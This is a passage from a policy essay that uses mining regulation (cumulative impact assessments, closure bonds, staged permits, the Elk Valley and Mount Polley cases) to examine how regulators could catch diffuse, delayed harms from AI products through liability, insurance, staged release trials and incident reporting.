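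*Cumulative impact assessments and Sámi indigenous rights* (2023), a briefing from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, recommends several rules that would have addressed the dispute. Communities should own their data and receive funding that does not depend on the project going ahead. Assessors should count the losses from existing projects before considering a new one, and state openly what total would be too much. Refusing the project must be a possible result. An advance assessment could do all of this except provide the funding, if someone required it to.

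A regional plan does not guarantee that total pollution stays at a safe level either. In 2013 British Columbia ordered Teck Resources, which then ran all five coal mines in the Elk Valley, to write a plan for the whole valley, which the province approved in 2014. The Auditor General found that the valley permit allowed more selenium than the province's own guidelines for protecting aquatic life and human health. The mines had already been running for decades, so the permit's limits reflected existing damage.

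A study of a whole population can detect harms from AI whichever products its members use. The American payroll research on young workers took this approach, and it would have found the same gap in employment if the products of a hundred small companies had caused it. However, such a study can't isolate AI's share of the effect, and it needs several years of data.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national authorities and the Commission publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks across all the very large platforms. The report can identify a problem that appears on several services, but it relies heavily on what each company reports about its own services, so it doesn't measure the combined harm to a person who uses all of them.

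Communities could also lead their own studies. A teachers' union could test a sample of pupils without AI every year, whatever tools the schools were using, and keep the results. If a provider paid for the tests, the union would want the freedom to publish, which Gabna lacked. It would also need to start testing before a school brought in a new tutoring service, or it could not tell what the pupils had lost.

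### Closure bonds, insurance and liability

Mine owners deposit closure bonds in advance to pay for clean-up. These bonds are among the few tools designed for a harm that outlasts the company. But the amount depends on a forecast of clean-up costs, and Canadian governments have often collected much less than the forecast.

| Bonds held (Canadian dollars) | Held | Estimated cost | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
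| Alberta, oil sands and coal mines, 2025 | $2.6 billion | $52.7 billion | 5% |
| British Columbia, all mines, 2016 | $0.9 billion | $2.1 billion | 43% |
| Elk Valley coal mines, water treatment over 60 years | $3.7 billion | $6.4 billion | 58% |

The Elk Valley row comes from Wildsight, which used an independent consultant's cost estimate. More than $900 million of the $3.7 billion is the province's contribution under an incentive scheme, so the company's share covers less than half of the estimated cost. Some of the gap remains elsewhere in British Columbia, where a later investigation by The Narwhal and The Globe and Mail found the province $753 million short of the estimated cost of cleaning up its mines.

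Alberta's shortfall is mostly deliberate. Yewchuk and Olszynski (2025), in *The 2025 Mine Financial Security Program Update*, explain that an oil sands mine makes no substantial payments until it has 15 years of reserves left, and then adds 10% of its estimated closure cost each year. In 2025 the Syncrude mine became the first to make such a payment. Alberta had collected no security of any kind from an oil sands mine in the previous ten years. If oil prices collapsed before the other mines reached that point, their owners might fail without having paid. The closure cost estimates are also doubtful. Their total rose by 60% in two years and then fell by $4.6 billion in one, and the regulator and the industry refuse to publish the figures for each mine.

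Money alone doesn't ensure that a mine site is cleaned up. *Regulating mine rehabilitation*, a report by the Audit Office of New South Wales, found that the Australian state was not effectively monitoring whether large mines met their rehabilitation duties, though the office thought reforms from 2021 could help. In 2016, British Columbia's government estimated that about a tenth of its major mines had, or would need, water treatment that might go on forever.

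The EU's AI Act does not require providers to set money aside for later harm. Insurance could serve a similar purpose, because the insurer can still pay if the company fails and can charge careless companies more. But one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders' customers in the same week, and insurers are especially reluctant to cover that kind of loss. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

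Liability law may do more to catch delayed harms. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, including AI. Victims must show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the company was careless. Courts can presume the defect or its link to the harm when the technology makes proof too difficult. The usual ten-year limit for bringing a claim extends to 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear. Damage to mental health counts if it is medically recognised.

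That would help the family of a user who came to serious harm, but not someone whom a chatbot had made slightly lonelier or a graduate whom nobody hired. Diffuse harms may need a shared fund instead. The United States has one for coal miners with black lung disease, which pays when no responsible employer is left. A tax on coal finances it but has fallen so far short that the fund owes the Treasury billions of dollars. A levy on AI providers would face the same difficulty, and someone would have to estimate the harm before setting the rate.

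### Staged permits and staged release

Regulators can also approve a mine in steps and check each one before allowing the next. At the Mount Polley copper and gold mine in British Columbia, the ministry approved repeated increases in the height of the tailings dam. In August 2014 the dam failed and released about 25 million cubic metres of wastewater and tailings. An expert panel concluded that the dam would have held if the owner had flattened its outer slope as the original design proposed. The Auditor General found that the ministry had not checked whether the company was following the design, and had done no geotechnical inspections for several years. The advance work was therefore sound on this point, but the ministry approved later increases without checking them against it.

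Environment ministry staff concluded that the selenium levels proposed for an expansion of the Line Creek mine in the Elk Valley would probably not protect the environment, and the official responsible could not approve the permit. The provincial cabinet then overruled them and granted it. This was the first time the cabinet had used its power to do so, and it did not publish its reasons.

A staged release of an AI model can take much smaller steps, but a short trial misses slow harms, as the GPT-4o update showed. A longer trial could also catch small changes that add up.

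Suppose each of five updates makes users lonelier by 0.03 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one update, a company would need about 17,400 people on the new version and as many on the old one. If it instead kept one group on the original version through all five updates, the gap would reach 0.15 standard deviations, assuming the effects add up, and about 700 people in each group would be enough. The required number falls with the square of the effect, so an effect five times larger needs one twenty-fifth of the people.

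| What the company compares | Difference in loneliness | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One update with the version before it | 0.03 | About 17,400 |
| Five updates together with the original version | 0.15 | About 700 |

The cheaper design takes longer. The company would have to keep an old model running, with up-to-date security fixes, and ask people the same questions for a year or two. Some participants would leave or start using a rival's chatbot, which would blur the comparison. Everyone else would have been using the newer versions throughout, so the trial would limit the harm only if the company could still reverse it. Before the trial starts, an advance assessment should specify what to measure and what result would stop the release, so that the company can't decide after seeing the figures that a difference of 0.15 is acceptable.

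### Incident reporting

Incident reports catch harms that nobody forecast, because they start from something that has already gone wrong. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice must tell the AI Office about serious incidents within deadlines such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

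A report needs an event, though, and a company must first suspect that its model was involved. Nobody could have filed a report on the selenium in the Elk Valley, because there was no single event to report. The same is true of loneliness, lost skills and unadvertised jobs. Even deaths are difficult to report, because a coroner may never learn that the person had been talking to a chatbot.

Counting minor cases would help more with diffuse harms than describing serious ones. A California law signed in October 2025 moves towards this by requiring companies that run companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. They won't have to report how many users they have, so a rise in referrals could mean that more people were in distress, that more people had signed up or that the software had become better at detecting distress. An advance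 assessment could prevent this confusion by setting out how the company will recognise a crisis and which users it will count.
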